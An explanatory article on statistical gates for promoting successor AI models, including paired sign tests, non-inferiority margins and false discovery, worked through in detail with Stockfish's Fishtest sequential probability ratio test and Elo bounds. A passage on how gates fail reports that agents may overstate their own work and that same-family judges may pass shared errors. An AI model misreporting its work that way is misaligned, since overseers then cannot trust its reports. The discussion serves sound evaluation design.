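# Statistical tests for promoting successor models in automated AI research

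## Replacing a model with its successor

Developers of an AI system usually put one version to use, change something in it (the training data, say, or a single number in a search routine), and then have to decide whether the changed version should replace the old one. The version in use is the *incumbent* and the new one is the *candidate*. Developers can't test both on every task they will ever meet, so they need a rule, called the *promotion gate*, for deciding from a finite set of test results whether to replace the incumbent.

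Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*. Let V(A) be the average score of the incumbent A over the whole population of tasks it is meant for, and V(B) the same average for the candidate B. The true improvement is Δ = V(B) − V(A). Testers do not observe Δ, so they have to decide whether to accept B based on the average difference in scores on n tasks drawn from that population. Accepting a candidate whose Δ is zero or less is a *false promotion*.

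Wrongly promoting a model affects later decisions, because the next candidate starts from the promoted model. If version 3 is worse than version 2 but is promoted anyway, the developers will measure version 4 against version 3, and a version 4 that merely repairs the damage will look like progress. Wrongly rejecting a better candidate is harder to notice, since nobody builds anything on the rejected version.

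### How much of the building AI systems now do

AI systems already do much of the work of making their successors. In its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) writing and running code, fixing research infrastructure and running experiments. In some projects, they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, but AISI notes that as AI systems do more of the work, each generation has more influence on the next.

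Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic, its developer, merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). By early November the share was 90%, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Research is harder to count than code, and in September Anthropic proposed a separate measure for it in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By that measure, Claude "led" 26% of the research and development work in August and collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of it fully autonomously, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Claude had led none of the work in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise, as Huamani (2026) explains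 in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*.

Faster development means more promotion decisions each year. METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

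Whether a person makes the promotion decision depends on the size of the change. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people at the company still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Companies often promote a new model before its public release by using it in their own research, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Many smaller decisions, below the level of whole models, are made without a person. For example, each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives that model code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes fixed correctness checks. The model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code, and each time it must keep or drop the change. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold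 in April 2026.

### Noise and pairing

A candidate model can outscore the current one by chance. Suppose both have a 70% chance of passing any given task, and each is tested on its own 200 tasks. The standard error of each score, which is its typical error, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. The standard error of the gap between the scores is about 4.6 points. The candidate will therefore score three or more points higher roughly one time in four, even though it is no better. A gate that accepts whichever model scores higher will promote this candidate nearly half the time.

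Published comparisons between model generations are often about the size of one by Anthropic, which collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and had successive Claude models propose a next step. A Claude judge rated the model's suggestion better than the human's 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview. With 129 items, 51% is not statistically distinguishable from 50%. The 13-point gap between the two models is about twice its standard error if the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples, which is decent but not strong evidence of a difference.

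Both models faced the same 129 moments, so a more sensitive analysis is possible. A *paired comparison* runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks and looks only at the tasks where their results differ. Suppose that of 200 tasks, both systems pass 125 and both fail 45. Those 170 tasks give no evidence about which system is better. The other 30 are the *discordant items*, of which the candidate alone passes 20 and the incumbent alone passes 10. If the candidate were no better than the incumbent, it would have at most a 50% chance of being the one that passes each discordant item, and at most a 4.9% chance of passing 20 or more of the 30. Sun and colleagues use this calculation, called the sign test, in their own gate.

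The candidate scores 72.5% and the incumbent 67.5%. The same scores could have come from 80 tasks on which the systems disagreed, with the candidate right on 45 and the incumbent on 35. A candidate no better than the incumbent would then have about a 16% chance of doing at least that well. To judge a promotion, testers therefore need to know how often the systems disagreed as well as their scores. With 30 disagreements in 200 tasks, the standard error of the gap is about 2.7 points, compared with 4.6 if the two scores are treated as independent.

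### Accepting wrongly and rejecting wrongly

A common convention is to accept a candidate only if a result at least as good as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time without any real improvement. This limits *false acceptance* but not *false rejection*. For example, a candidate that truly wins 60% of the discordant items has a real gain of three percentage points at the rate of disagreement above. With 30 discordant items, it needs 20 wins to pass and will fall short about 71% of the time. With ten times as many tasks, and so about 300 discordant items, it needs 165 wins and will fall short only about 3% of the time. For a given candidate and limit on false acceptance, testers can make false rejections rarer only by collecting more evidence.

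Small gains make this expensive, and in games they are the usual kind. Players and programmers measure playing strength on the Elo scale, on which an advantage of d points predicts an average score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. A 100-point advantage predicts a score of 64%. A 2-point advantage predicts about 50.3%. If no game ended in a draw, it would take about 120,000 games for that sliver above one half to reach twice its standard error. Draws reduce the spread of results and with it the number of games, but the order of magnitude explains why the makers of the chess engine Stockfish use a sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which adds up the evidence game by game and stops once it is strong enough either way.

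### Better, or not much worse

The tests so far have been tests of *superiority*, which require evidence that the candidate is better. Often that is the wrong requirement. A developer who simplifies some code or makes a model cheaper to run does not expect a higher score and only wants assurance that nothing has broken. The right test is then a *non-inferiority* test. The developer fixes in advance the largest loss they will tolerate, called the *non-inferiority margin*, and accepts the candidate if the evidence rules out a larger loss. A false promotion here means accepting a candidate that is worse by more than the margin.

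People easily confuse showing that a candidate is not worse than the incumbent by more than a set margin with failing to find a difference, which is weak grounds for replacement when the test is small. Suppose the margin is two points, and on 200 tasks the two models each win 15 of the 30 discordant items. At the usual 5% limit, the data are still compatible with a true loss of up to 4.5 points, so the candidate should not pass. Now suppose that on 2,000 tasks the candidate wins 148 discordant items and loses 152. It passes despite scoring slightly lower, because the data rule out a loss of more than about 1.6 points.

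Losses within the margin can add up over a long chain of successors. If ten successive candidates are each one point worse than their predecessor, all of them can correctly pass under a two-point margin, and the tenth will be ten points worse than the version the developers started with.

### Many tests in a row

A 5% limit on false positives applies to a single test. With twenty independent tests of candidates that are no better than the incumbent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The score of a candidate that passes will also overstate its quality, because the candidate was selected for that score. This upward bias is called the *winner's curse*. Keeping the best of several candidates tested at once introduces the same bias within a single round.

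There are two different things a developer might want to limit over a whole run of tests. One is the chance that the run contains any false promotion at all (statisticians call it the family-wise error rate). The other is the share of false ones among the promotions (the false discovery rate, when averaged over many runs). Consider a run of 200 candidates, of which 20 are real improvements and 180 are exactly as good as the incumbent, and a test that catches a real improvement 80% of the time when its limit is 5%. Tightening the limit gives roughly these results:

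| What the developer limits | Limit for each test | Real gains promoted, of 20 | False promotions, of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each test separately | 5% | 16 | 9 |
| The share of false promotions, to a tenth | 0.6% | 10 | 1 |
| The chance of any false promotion, to 5% | 0.025% | 3 | none in 19 runs out of 20 |

Under the ordinary 5% rule, more than a third of promotions bring no real gain, because useless candidates far outnumber useful ones. The strictest rule prevents nearly all false promotions but also rejects 17 of the 20 real improvements.

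Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends on how much harm a false promotion does. Sun and colleagues had a language model propose changes to a classification program over 200 rounds, with a gate that kept the candidate with the largest measured gain on a fixed set of 2,000 examples. About 19% of the promotions were false, but the final program was about seven percentage points better than the first on examples the gate had never used. When the bad steps are small and the good ones outweigh them, limiting the share of false promotions seems enough, and perhaps even that is stricter than necessary. Limiting the share seems a poor standard for a release to millions of users, or for a model that will go on to write and test its own successors, because one bad promotion can do more harm than several good ones can make up for. Some gates track the evidence over a run with e-values, which testers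 can check at any time without invalidating the test.

### Four ways a gate can fail

These calculations address errors caused by noise, which larger tests, pairing and stricter limits reduce. But they assume that whoever made the candidate knew nothing about the particular tasks in the test.

Reusing the same test breaks that assumption. If a developer or an agent sees which changes scored well on a set of tasks and designs the next change accordingly, later candidates are partly fitted to those tasks and can improve on them without improving on anything else. Sun and colleagues point out that the standard corrections for multiple tests do not cover this, because they account for the number of tests but not for what the designer learned from them. Even learning only whether a candidate was accepted or rejected gives the designer a little information about the test.

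A gate can also fail because its measure leaves out something important. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents looked for ways to have a weaker model supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and running the same measure on more examples would not have revealed this.

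The last failure is influence over the test by the system under test, or by a close relative of it. This need not involve any intent. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase before they merge, and a Claude judge decides whether Claude's coding sessions count as successes. The reviewer is useful: by the company's retrospective analysis it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. But a judge that shares the blind spots of the candidate will pass the errors that come from them, however many sessions it grades, and agents that report on their own work may overstate it, as Owen and Bye (2026) warn in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

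## Stockfish's sequential test

Stockfish is a free chess engine, a program that analyses positions and chooses moves. As of November 2026, it was the strongest engine that runs on ordinary processors. Since 2013, the volunteers who write it have tested changes to its play on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers on which the changed version plays the current one. By November 2026, the network had played more than 10.3 billion games, using over 20,900 years of processor time, or about a minute per game.

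### From proposal to verdict

Anyone who can program may propose a change. The developer copies Stockfish's source code, changes one thing and submits the new version to the Fishtest server. According to Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest*, volunteers' machines, called *workers*, download both versions and an *opening book* (a file of starting positions), compile the programs, play a batch of games and upload the results. In the usual first test, each program has ten seconds for the whole game plus a tenth of a second per move. The server applies the sequential test to the results as they come in.

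Maintainers review every change that passes the test, and they expect a larger benefit from a complicated one, as Stockfish's *Creating my first test* explains. A developer whose change fails can try variants of the same idea, but Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* sets a limit of four or five tries to reduce the chance that one passes by luck.

Fishtest's earliest tests had a fixed length of 16,000 fast games followed by 60,000 slower ones for each change, according to the forum thread *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing*. Gary Linscott reported there that the network had at most six computers running at once. With so little computing power, Fishtest could not spare the games that a fixed length wastes on changes that are clearly good or bad long before the end.

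### Wald's test

The US Navy had the same problem during the Second World War. To compare two projectile designs, it fired them in pairs and recorded which did better in each pair. The standard method was to fix the number of pairs beforehand, say 1,000, and to call a design superior if it won more than 53% of them. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that an experienced officer would often see which design was better after a few hundred rounds. Two government statisticians, W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman, worked on the problem without fully solving it and took it to Abraham Wald, who invented the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) to solve it, as QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts.

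Wald's test compares two definite hypotheses. Take a candidate and an incumbent that attempt the same tasks, and look only at the discordant items. Let H0 be the hypothesis that the candidate wins 50% of these and H1 the hypothesis that it wins 60%. A win is more probable under H1, by a factor of 0.6/0.5. A loss is less probable under H1, by a factor of 0.4/0.5. Multiplying these factors together gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the whole record is under H1 than under H0. It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply, so the test keeps a running total called the *log-likelihood ratio* (LLR):

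- each win adds ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182;
- each loss subtracts 0.223, because ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.223.

The tester promotes the candidate when the total reaches an upper limit B, rejects it when the total falls to a lower limit A, and otherwise collects another result. The tester chooses A and B to give the desired error rates. *More on the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Lauritzen, 2004) gives a short argument for how to choose them.

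Consider any sequence of results that ends in promotion. When the test stops, the LLR is at least B, so this sequence is at least e^B times as probable under H1 as under H0. That is true of every sequence that ends in promotion, whatever its length. Adding up the probabilities of all of them gives

P(promote, if H1 is true) ≥ e^B × P(promote, if H0 is true).

Call the chance of promoting under H0 α and the chance of rejecting under H1 β. The inequality then reads 1 − β ≥ e^B α, or B ≤ ln((1 − β)/α). The same argument with the hypotheses exchanged gives A ≥ ln(β/(1 − α)). If each result moves the total only slightly, the test stops almost exactly on a limit, and both inequalities are nearly equalities. For error rates of 5% each,

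B = ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94, and A = −2.94.

Stockfish uses these limits. In words, the server stops when the results are 19 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other.

The argument assumes that the test ends. It does, because the LLR drifts downwards on average if H0 is true and upwards if H1 is true, so it must eventually cross one limit or the other. The LLR also tends to go slightly past the limit, and this overshoot makes the test a little stricter than intended. QuantEcon simulated a case in which the test usually ended after one or two observations. With targets of 5% and 10%, the actual error rates were 1.2% and 2.2%. Chess tests have almost no overshoot, since a single result barely changes the LLR.

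### Stopping early

In the previous section's example, the candidate won 20 of 30 discordant items, just enough to pass an ordinary test at the 5% limit. In the SPRT above, the same record totals 20 × 0.182 − 10 × 0.223, or about 1.4. That is roughly half of what promotion requires, so the test would continue.

The SPRT requires more evidence because it lets the tester look at the results at any time. The ordinary 5% limit holds only if the tester fixes the number of items in advance and looks once. A tester who plans for 30 items might check after five and find that the candidate has won them all. A candidate exactly as good as the incumbent does that one time in 32, which is within the 5% limit, so the tester stops and promotes it. Had the candidate lost one of the five, the tester would have continued and checked again later, giving a lucky streak another chance to count. In a large test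 with ten evenly spaced checks, an equally good candidate passes at one of them about 17% of the time, and it will eventually pass if the tester keeps checking indefinitely.

Five straight wins bring the SPRT total to only 0.9, and a candidate would need 17 in a row to pass. Lauritzen's argument sums over every sequence that ends in promotion, whenever it ends, so the chance of promoting under H0 cannot exceed 1/19, or 5.3%, however often the tester checks the total.

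That protection holds only if the tester obeys the limits. Promoting early, at a total of 2, would raise the ceiling on false promotions from 5.3% to 13.5%. The Stockfish project therefore tells developers never to stop a standard test by hand unless they find a critical bug very early on.

People can easily misapply the test's error rates, as one forum exchange shows. In *The SPRT without draw model, elo model or whatever*, Michel Van den Bergh, who worked out much of Fishtest's statistics and posts as Michel, published a short program for running the test. Another user entered a match of 637 wins, 1,271 draws and 559 losses, with all the losses first, and the program reported that the candidate had failed. The final total, 2.40, was between the limits, but the losses had pushed it below the lower limit on the way. Van den Bergh replied that the error rates assume the test stops when the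 total crosses a limit, so they don't apply to a total calculated afterwards for a match of some other length.

### Why Fishtest plays games in pairs

A starting position may favour White or Black, so Fishtest plays two games from each position, with the candidate taking White in one and Black in the other. If the position is so good for White that White wins both games, each program scores one point and the pair gives no evidence about which is stronger.

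Fishtest makes use of this by scoring each pair of games as a unit. The candidate can get 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points from a pair, and the *pentanomial model* is named after these five outcomes. Two draws count the same as a win and a loss, since both total one point. A test that counts wins, draws and losses separately would instead treat the win and the loss as independent results, and the difference between them as random noise.

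The saving depends on how strongly the two results in a pair offset each other. Michel (2019), in *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model*, found that with the opening book of the time, the variance was about 15% lower than the independent model implied. Kai Laskos had earlier found 17% in a smaller experiment. The number of games needed falls in the same proportion as the variance.

Michel wondered whether the cause was the openings or the similarity of the two programs, which might play alike from the same position. In Laskos's test with a fixed amount of search per move, two successive versions of Stockfish showed the same 12% reduction as two versions much further apart, which suggests the cause was the openings. But when he played a version against an exact copy of itself under those conditions, the two games in each pair had the same moves, with the programs' sides swapped. The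 variance calculated from pairs was therefore zero, even though the variance calculated from individual games would have been large.

### Unknown draw rates and normalized Elo

Wald's test needs hypotheses that give a probability to every possible result. "The candidate is two Elo points stronger" is not enough, because it fixes the average score but not the draw rate. Stockfish used to complete its hypotheses with a model of draws and a special Elo scale, a procedure that Michel had suggested and later called "ridiculously circuitous".

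He proposed the *generalized SPRT* in its place. For each of the two hypotheses, the server finds the outcome probabilities that best fit the results so far while agreeing with that hypothesis. It then compares how well the two sets of probabilities fit. Fishtest now does this with the five outcomes of a pair, according to Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*. With this change, the inequality derived above is no longer an exact proof. Theory shows only that the generalized test behaves like Wald's as the error rates approach zero, so for 5% limits Stockfish also relies on simulations.

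The remaining difficulty is the unit of strength. How many games it takes to detect a gain of two Elo points depends on the spread of the results, and the spread depends on the draw rate and the opening book. A new book would change the length of every test. Fishtest avoids this by measuring strength in *normalized Elo*. If s is the candidate's average score per game and σ the standard deviation per game, estimated from pairs, then

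t = (s − ½)/σ, and normalized Elo = 347.4 × t.

The constant is 800/ln 10. It makes normalized and ordinary Elo agree for small differences when there are no draws and the openings are balanced. With the two hypotheses written as t0 and t1, and N games played, the LLR is approximately

LLR ≈ N (t1 − t0) (t − (t0 + t1)/2).

This is what Wald's test gives for results that follow a bell curve. The total rises when the candidate does better than the midpoint between the hypotheses and falls when it does worse.

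The formula also shows how many games a sequential test saves. Fishtest checks simplifications with bounds of −1.75 and 0.25 normalized Elo. A fixed-length test that distinguished between these bounds with 5% error rates would need about 327,000 games. The SPRT needs about 160,000 on average if the candidate's true strength is at either bound, and about 262,000 if it is halfway between them, which is the worst case. A candidate well outside the bounds needs far fewer. An individual SPRT can still run longer than the fixed-length test because it has no maximum length.

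### A simplification from August 2025

In August 2025 Shawn Xu submitted a change with the title "Simplify separate malus formulas". A malus is a penalty that the engine gives to moves that turned out badly earlier in its search. Xu's version had simpler formulas for it, so the change only had to do no harm, and the bounds were −1.75 and 0.25. The commit message, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250824-1755* (2025), gives the results of 16,352 games, or 8,176 pairs:

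| Candidate's points from the pair | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1½ | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 54 | 1,832 | 4,157 | 2,080 | 53 |

Slightly more than half of the pairs were level. The candidate won 2,133 of the others and lost 1,886.

The candidate scored 8,299 points in all, an average of 0.50752 per game. The average score within a pair has a standard deviation of 0.182, and multiplying by √2 converts this to σ = 0.2574 per game. So

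t = 0.00752/0.2574 = 0.0292,

which is 10.2 in normalized Elo. Dividing the bounds by 347.4 gives t0 = −0.00504 and t1 = 0.00072. They are 0.00576 apart, with a midpoint of −0.00216. Hence

LLR ≈ 16,352 × 0.00576 × (0.0292 + 0.00216) = 2.95.

Fishtest reported a total of 2.95, just past the limit of 2.94, so the change passed. The overshoot is small because even a pair in which the candidate wins both games adds only about 0.02 to the total.

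Pairing roughly halved the number of games this test needed. The variance per game is 0.129 if the 4,336 wins, 7,926 draws and 4,090 losses are treated as independent games, but 0.066 if it is calculated from the pairs. With the larger variance, the same games would have brought the LLR to only about 1.5, and the test would have had to continue. The reduction is much greater than the 15% of 2019 because Fishtest now uses openings that favour one side more heavily.

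The estimate that Xu's simplification made Stockfish 10 points stronger is probably too high. The winner's curse is especially strong in changes that pass quickly, because good luck helps to end a test early. The Stockfish project warns that such estimates are unbiased only if failed changes are counted too. Xu's change then played 94,014 games at a slower time control and passed again with an LLR of 2.94. The same calculation gives a gain of 1.1 normalized Elo for those games. The slower time control could explain part of the drop, but a gain near zero is much more plausible for a simplification.

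### Faulty machines

The test assumes that the results are sound, but they come from volunteers' computers. An overloaded machine might cause one program to run out of time, or a machine might have compiled one of the two versions badly. The pentanomial model requires the five outcomes to have the same probabilities on every machine, and Fishtest checks this.

For each worker, the server computes a *residual*, which measures how far its results are from the average for the test. A chi-squared test, which compares the number of times each outcome occurred with the number expected, identifies workers whose results deviate too much to be explained by chance. In Xu's test, for example, the candidate lost both games in 54 of 8,176 pairs. A worker that played 400 pairs should therefore have had two or three double losses, and twenty would be a strong sign that something was wrong with the machine.

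Fishtest's pages show ordinary residuals in green and exceptional ones in yellow or red. With many workers, a few residuals will look odd by chance, so Stockfish treats a yellow or red one as a concern mainly when the same worker gets one regularly. Fishtest also purges suspect results automatically, but developers can turn this off. They may want to do so when a change affects how the engine manages its time or works differently on different operating systems, because a real effect that appears only on some machines looks like a fault.

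The check compares workers with one another, so it cannot find an error that they all share. Stockfish's instructions contain an example of such an error, which somebody had to understand in order to prevent. When a change runs on more than eight threads, its author has to disable a setting that ties threads to particular processors, because otherwise the way Fishtest runs several games at once would slow down some large Windows machines and bias the result.

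### The limits of a pass

The Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* calls the SPRT the most important process in modern engine development and writes that its results "can be trusted". Specifically, the test guarantees that a simplification that truly loses 1.75 normalized Elo has about a 5% chance of passing, and one that loses more has a smaller chance. A simplification that truly gains 0.25 or more has at most about a 5% chance of failing. Between those two values, the chance of passing rises steadily from 5% to 95%, as a programmer who had simulated the test explained in *How (not) to use SPRT*. By design, a simplification that loses 0.5 normalized Elo is therefore more likely to pass than to fail.

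"Truly" here means on average over games like those in the test, played from the same opening book, at the same time control, on the machines that happen to be connected, and against the version that the candidate would replace. Each of these conditions can affect the result. The Stockfish project notes that changes are more likely to pass if they suit the testing book, and that their measured gain may shrink with a different book. When developers compared newer versions, which evaluate positions with a neural network, with Stockfish 11, which did not, the measured gap depended on how many workers had processors with instructions that speed up neural networks. A developer who expects a change to help mainly in long games may be able to test it at three minutes per side, because games at ten seconds per side might not show the benefit.

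The test is narrowest in its choice of opponent, since the candidate plays only a near-copy of itself. The Stockfish project cautions that Elo ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare. The site Next Chess Move plays 20,000 games between each development build and the much older Stockfish 14. This gives some protection against small losses adding up over many builds, though the opponent is still a version of Stockfish.

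## Stockfish's Elo bounds

In February 2026 Daniel Monroe proposed a simpler formula for one of the penalties in Stockfish's search. The new version passed the slower of its two tests with 59,502 wins, 59,499 losses and 114,771 draws, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260213-0615* (2026). If Monroe had submitted the change as an improvement, it would have failed with a level score after about 118,000 games. The sequential test differs between the two cases only in the two Elo values it compares, which the project chooses according to what it wants from a change.

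Stockfish's developers test changes meant to add strength with *gainer bounds*, and changes that only have to do no harm, such as simplifications, with *non-regression bounds*. Both kinds must pass a short test at ten seconds per side, then a long test at sixty seconds. The Chessprogramming Wiki lists Stockfish's bounds and the looser ones that suit weaker engines. The game counts below are for gainer bounds, calculated from the formula in the previous section with 5% error rates and all bounds treated as normalized Elo.

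| Engine | Gainer bounds | Non-regression bounds | Average games, true gain at either bound | Average games, true gain halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, short test | 0 and 2 | −1.75 and 0.25 | 160,000 | 262,000 |
| Stockfish, long test | 0.5 and 2.5 | −1.75 and 0.25 | 160,000 | 262,000 |
| Top 30 | 0 and 3 | −3 and 1 | 71,000 | 116,000 |
| Top 200 | 0 and 5 | −5 and 0 | 26,000 | 42,000 |
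| All others | 0 and 10 | −10 and 0 | 6,400 | 10,500 |

Stockfish was still using these gainer bounds in May 2026 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949*, 2026) and these non-regression bounds in August 2026 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620*, 2026).

These differences are small. With the openings Fishtest now uses, a gain of 2 normalized Elo raises the average score in short games from 50% to about 50.15%, which is about 1 point of ordinary Elo. Stockfish's *Useful data* estimates that a 1% increase in speed gained Stockfish about 2.1 points of ordinary Elo in short games and 1.4 in long ones.

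### The cost of narrow bounds

Halving the gap between the bounds quadruples the number of games. On average, each game moves the LLR by the gap multiplied by the distance between the candidate's true strength and the midpoint of the bounds. For a candidate whose strength equals one of the bounds, halving the gap also halves that distance, so the LLR moves a quarter as fast towards the same limit of 2.94.

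Ajedrecista found this by simulation in the forum thread *SPRT and narrowing of (elo1 - elo0) difference*, and Michel Van den Bergh then confirmed it with a formula. The simulations used an older Elo scale and a candidate whose strength was exactly halfway between the bounds, which is the slowest case. The test took an average of 30,720 games with bounds of 0 and 6, and 122,159 with bounds of 0 and 3. Individual tests varied widely in length. Of the 10,000 simulated with the narrower bounds, half ended within about 93,000 games, but one took 933,396.

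Van den Bergh has also described a variant of Wald's test that shortens the slowest tests and has a maximum length. For one pair of bounds, when the true strength is halfway between them, *2-SPRT* gives an average of 28,336 games for Wald's test and 25,363 for the variant. But when the true strength is at one of the bounds, where Wald's test is the fastest possible, the variant takes about 9% more games. Van den Bergh called the choice between them "mainly psychological".

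Developers of weaker engines can save far more games by widening the bounds. They usually have fewer computers, and one new search technique may gain many points. With bounds of 0 and 10, a test needs one twenty-fifth as many games as Stockfish's tests do. But a change truly worth 2 points would pass only about 15% of the time. That matters little to developers who still have 20-point ideas to try, but Stockfish would lose most of its improvements.

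### The chance of passing

A simple formula gives the chance that a candidate passes. Let k be the distance of its true strength above the midpoint of the bounds, divided by half the gap between them. Then k is 1 at the upper bound, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the lower bound. With 5% error rates,

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + 19^(−k)).

In other words, the odds of passing are 19^k to 1. For Stockfish's tests, this gives:

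| True gain, normalized Elo | Gainer, short test | Gainer, both tests | Simplification, one test | Simplification, both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.3% | under 0.01% | 32% | 10% |
| −0.75 | 0.6% | under 0.01% | 50% | 25% |
| −0.5 | 1.2% | under 0.01% | 68% | 46% |
| 0 | 5% | 0.06% | 90% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 0.9% | 98% | 95% |
| 1 | 50% | 9% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 95% | 77% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

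The columns for both tests assume that the candidate's true gain is the same in short and long games.

Stockfish therefore rejects most small improvements. A change truly worth half a point has less than a 1% chance of passing both gainer tests, although a hundred such changes would make the engine noticeably stronger. According to its rules, the project is this strict because it wants to minimize the risk of a regression and avoid unnecessary complexity. An accepted improvement usually adds code that somebody has to maintain, so a gain of half a point may not be worth having.

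### Small losses from simplifications

The same concern for complexity makes the project more lenient towards simplifications. Suppose developers submit forty simplifications, each of which truly weakens Stockfish by half a point. About 18 of them will pass both tests, and Stockfish will lose about 9 points. Developers would need four or five improvements worth 2 points each to make up the loss.

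How much Elo Stockfish loses this way depends on which code developers remove. If half of the proposed simplifications lose half a point and the other half gain half a point, the ones that gain Elo pass about twice as often, and the accepted changes gain nearly 0.2 points on average. The real mix may be less favourable, because much of the code had to pass gainer tests to be added. Removing it should lose some Elo on average, unless later changes have made it redundant.

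Stockfish could guard against small losses with narrower bounds, but the tests would take too many games. With bounds of −0.25 and 0.25, a neutral simplification would need about 4.2 million games on average and would still fail half the time. The project instead accepts some risk of a small loss in return for simpler code. According to its rules, it tries to reject losses, and even a neutral simplification can fail. The project also checks the total change in strength with long matches against older releases.

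For engines outside the top 30, the Chessprogramming Wiki's bounds for adding and removing code are mirror images. Testing a removal with −5 and 0 is equivalent to testing the old version against the new one with 0 and 5, so a feature stays if it would pass the test for adding it. Stockfish's non-regression bounds are slightly stricter than a mirror image. Reversing 0 and 2 would give −2 and 0, which would let a neutral simplification pass 95% of the time instead of 90%.

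### Why there are two tests

The share of accepted changes that are worthless depends on the mix of candidates as well as the error rate. Suppose that of 1,000 candidates, 100 are worth 2 points and 900 are worth nothing. The short test with bounds of 0 and 2 passes 95 of the good ones and 45 of the worthless ones, so about 32% of the changes it passes are worthless.

The long test removes nearly all of these. With its higher bounds of 0.5 and 2.5, a worthless change has a 1.2% chance of passing, but the test also rejects about a fifth of the good changes. The table compares the gates for these 1,000 candidates. The processor time comes from Stockfish's FAQ, which implies that one core takes about half a minute per short game and three minutes per long one.

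| Gate | Good changes passed, of 100 | Worthless changes passed, of 900 | Share of passes that are false | Processor-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short test only | 95 | 45 | 32% | 150 |
| Long test only | 81 | 11 | 12% | 720 |
| Both | 77 | about 0.5 | 0.7% | 300 |

Running both tests takes less than half the processor time of running the long test alone, because the short test eliminates most of the worthless candidates before they reach the long test.

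The example assumes that every good change is worth exactly 2 points, that its value doesn't depend on the time control, and that errors in the two tests are independent. The last assumption is safe for ordinary noise because the long test plays new games. But a change that passes the short test because it suits the opening book may well pass the long test for the same reason, since both tests normally use the same book. The value of the good changes matters more. If they are worth 1 point each, only about 9 of the 100 pass both tests, and the share of passes that are false rises to about 5%.

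Long games can also produce a different result because the change's true effect is different in them. Stefan Geschwentner's change to the search in December 2025 passed the short test after 141,120 games and the long one after 66,576, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251228-1355* (2025). The measured gain was about 2.2 normalized Elo in the short games and 4.2 in the long ones. Both figures are probably inflated because they come from tests the change passed, but they are consistent with a change that helps more when the engine has more time to search.

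Changes that help mainly in long games are a reason to make the short test easier than the long one. In the forum thread *Maximum ELO gain per test game played?*, Uri Blass defended the lower bounds that Fishtest then used for short games, because stricter ones would reject such changes before they were tested in long games. Another user, Zenmastur, asked how lower bounds in the short test could help a change pass the long one. They let more changes reach the long test but don't help them pass it.

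### The bounds of January 2020

In January 2020, the short test's bounds were −1 and 3 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20200115-1040*, 2020). With those bounds, a change that had no effect on strength had about a 19% chance of passing, nearly four times its chance now.

At the end of January 2020, Joost VandeVondele, a Stockfish maintainer, removed five recently accepted changes after a long match showed that the engine had lost strength. He had tested removing each change separately as a simplification, and all five removals passed. Removing them together also passed, after only 7,829 games, with 1,079 wins and 964 losses for the version without them. As a result, he announced stricter bounds in the commit message, which appears in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200131-1848* (2020).

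Users argued about the cause in Deberger's forum thread *Stockfish Reverts 5 Recent Patches* (2020). Lucasart first blamed developers for passing off all sorts of changes as simplifications and for "pervasive p-hacking", which means trying variants until one passes by luck. After another user pointed out that the five changes had passed as gainers, lucasart criticised the short test's bounds, which he thought filtered out almost nothing, and questioned the pentanomial model. Van den Bergh replied that anyone could check the model by simulation.

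Van den Bergh added that most submitted changes are "at best neutral". An earlier measurement found that their true effects roughly followed a bell curve with a mean of −1 Elo and a standard deviation of 1 Elo. This mix is much worse than the one in the example above, because only about one change in six would be an improvement and about one in 700 would gain 2 Elo or more.

Today's gate should let through few worthless or harmful changes. If the same curve held in normalized Elo, about 0.9% of submissions would pass both gainer tests, and the accepted changes would be worth about 1.4 points on average. Fewer than 1% of them would be worthless or harmful, compared with about 12% under the short test alone. The conversion between the scales is rough, and developers' ideas may have become better or worse since the measurement.

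### Repeated tries and bundles

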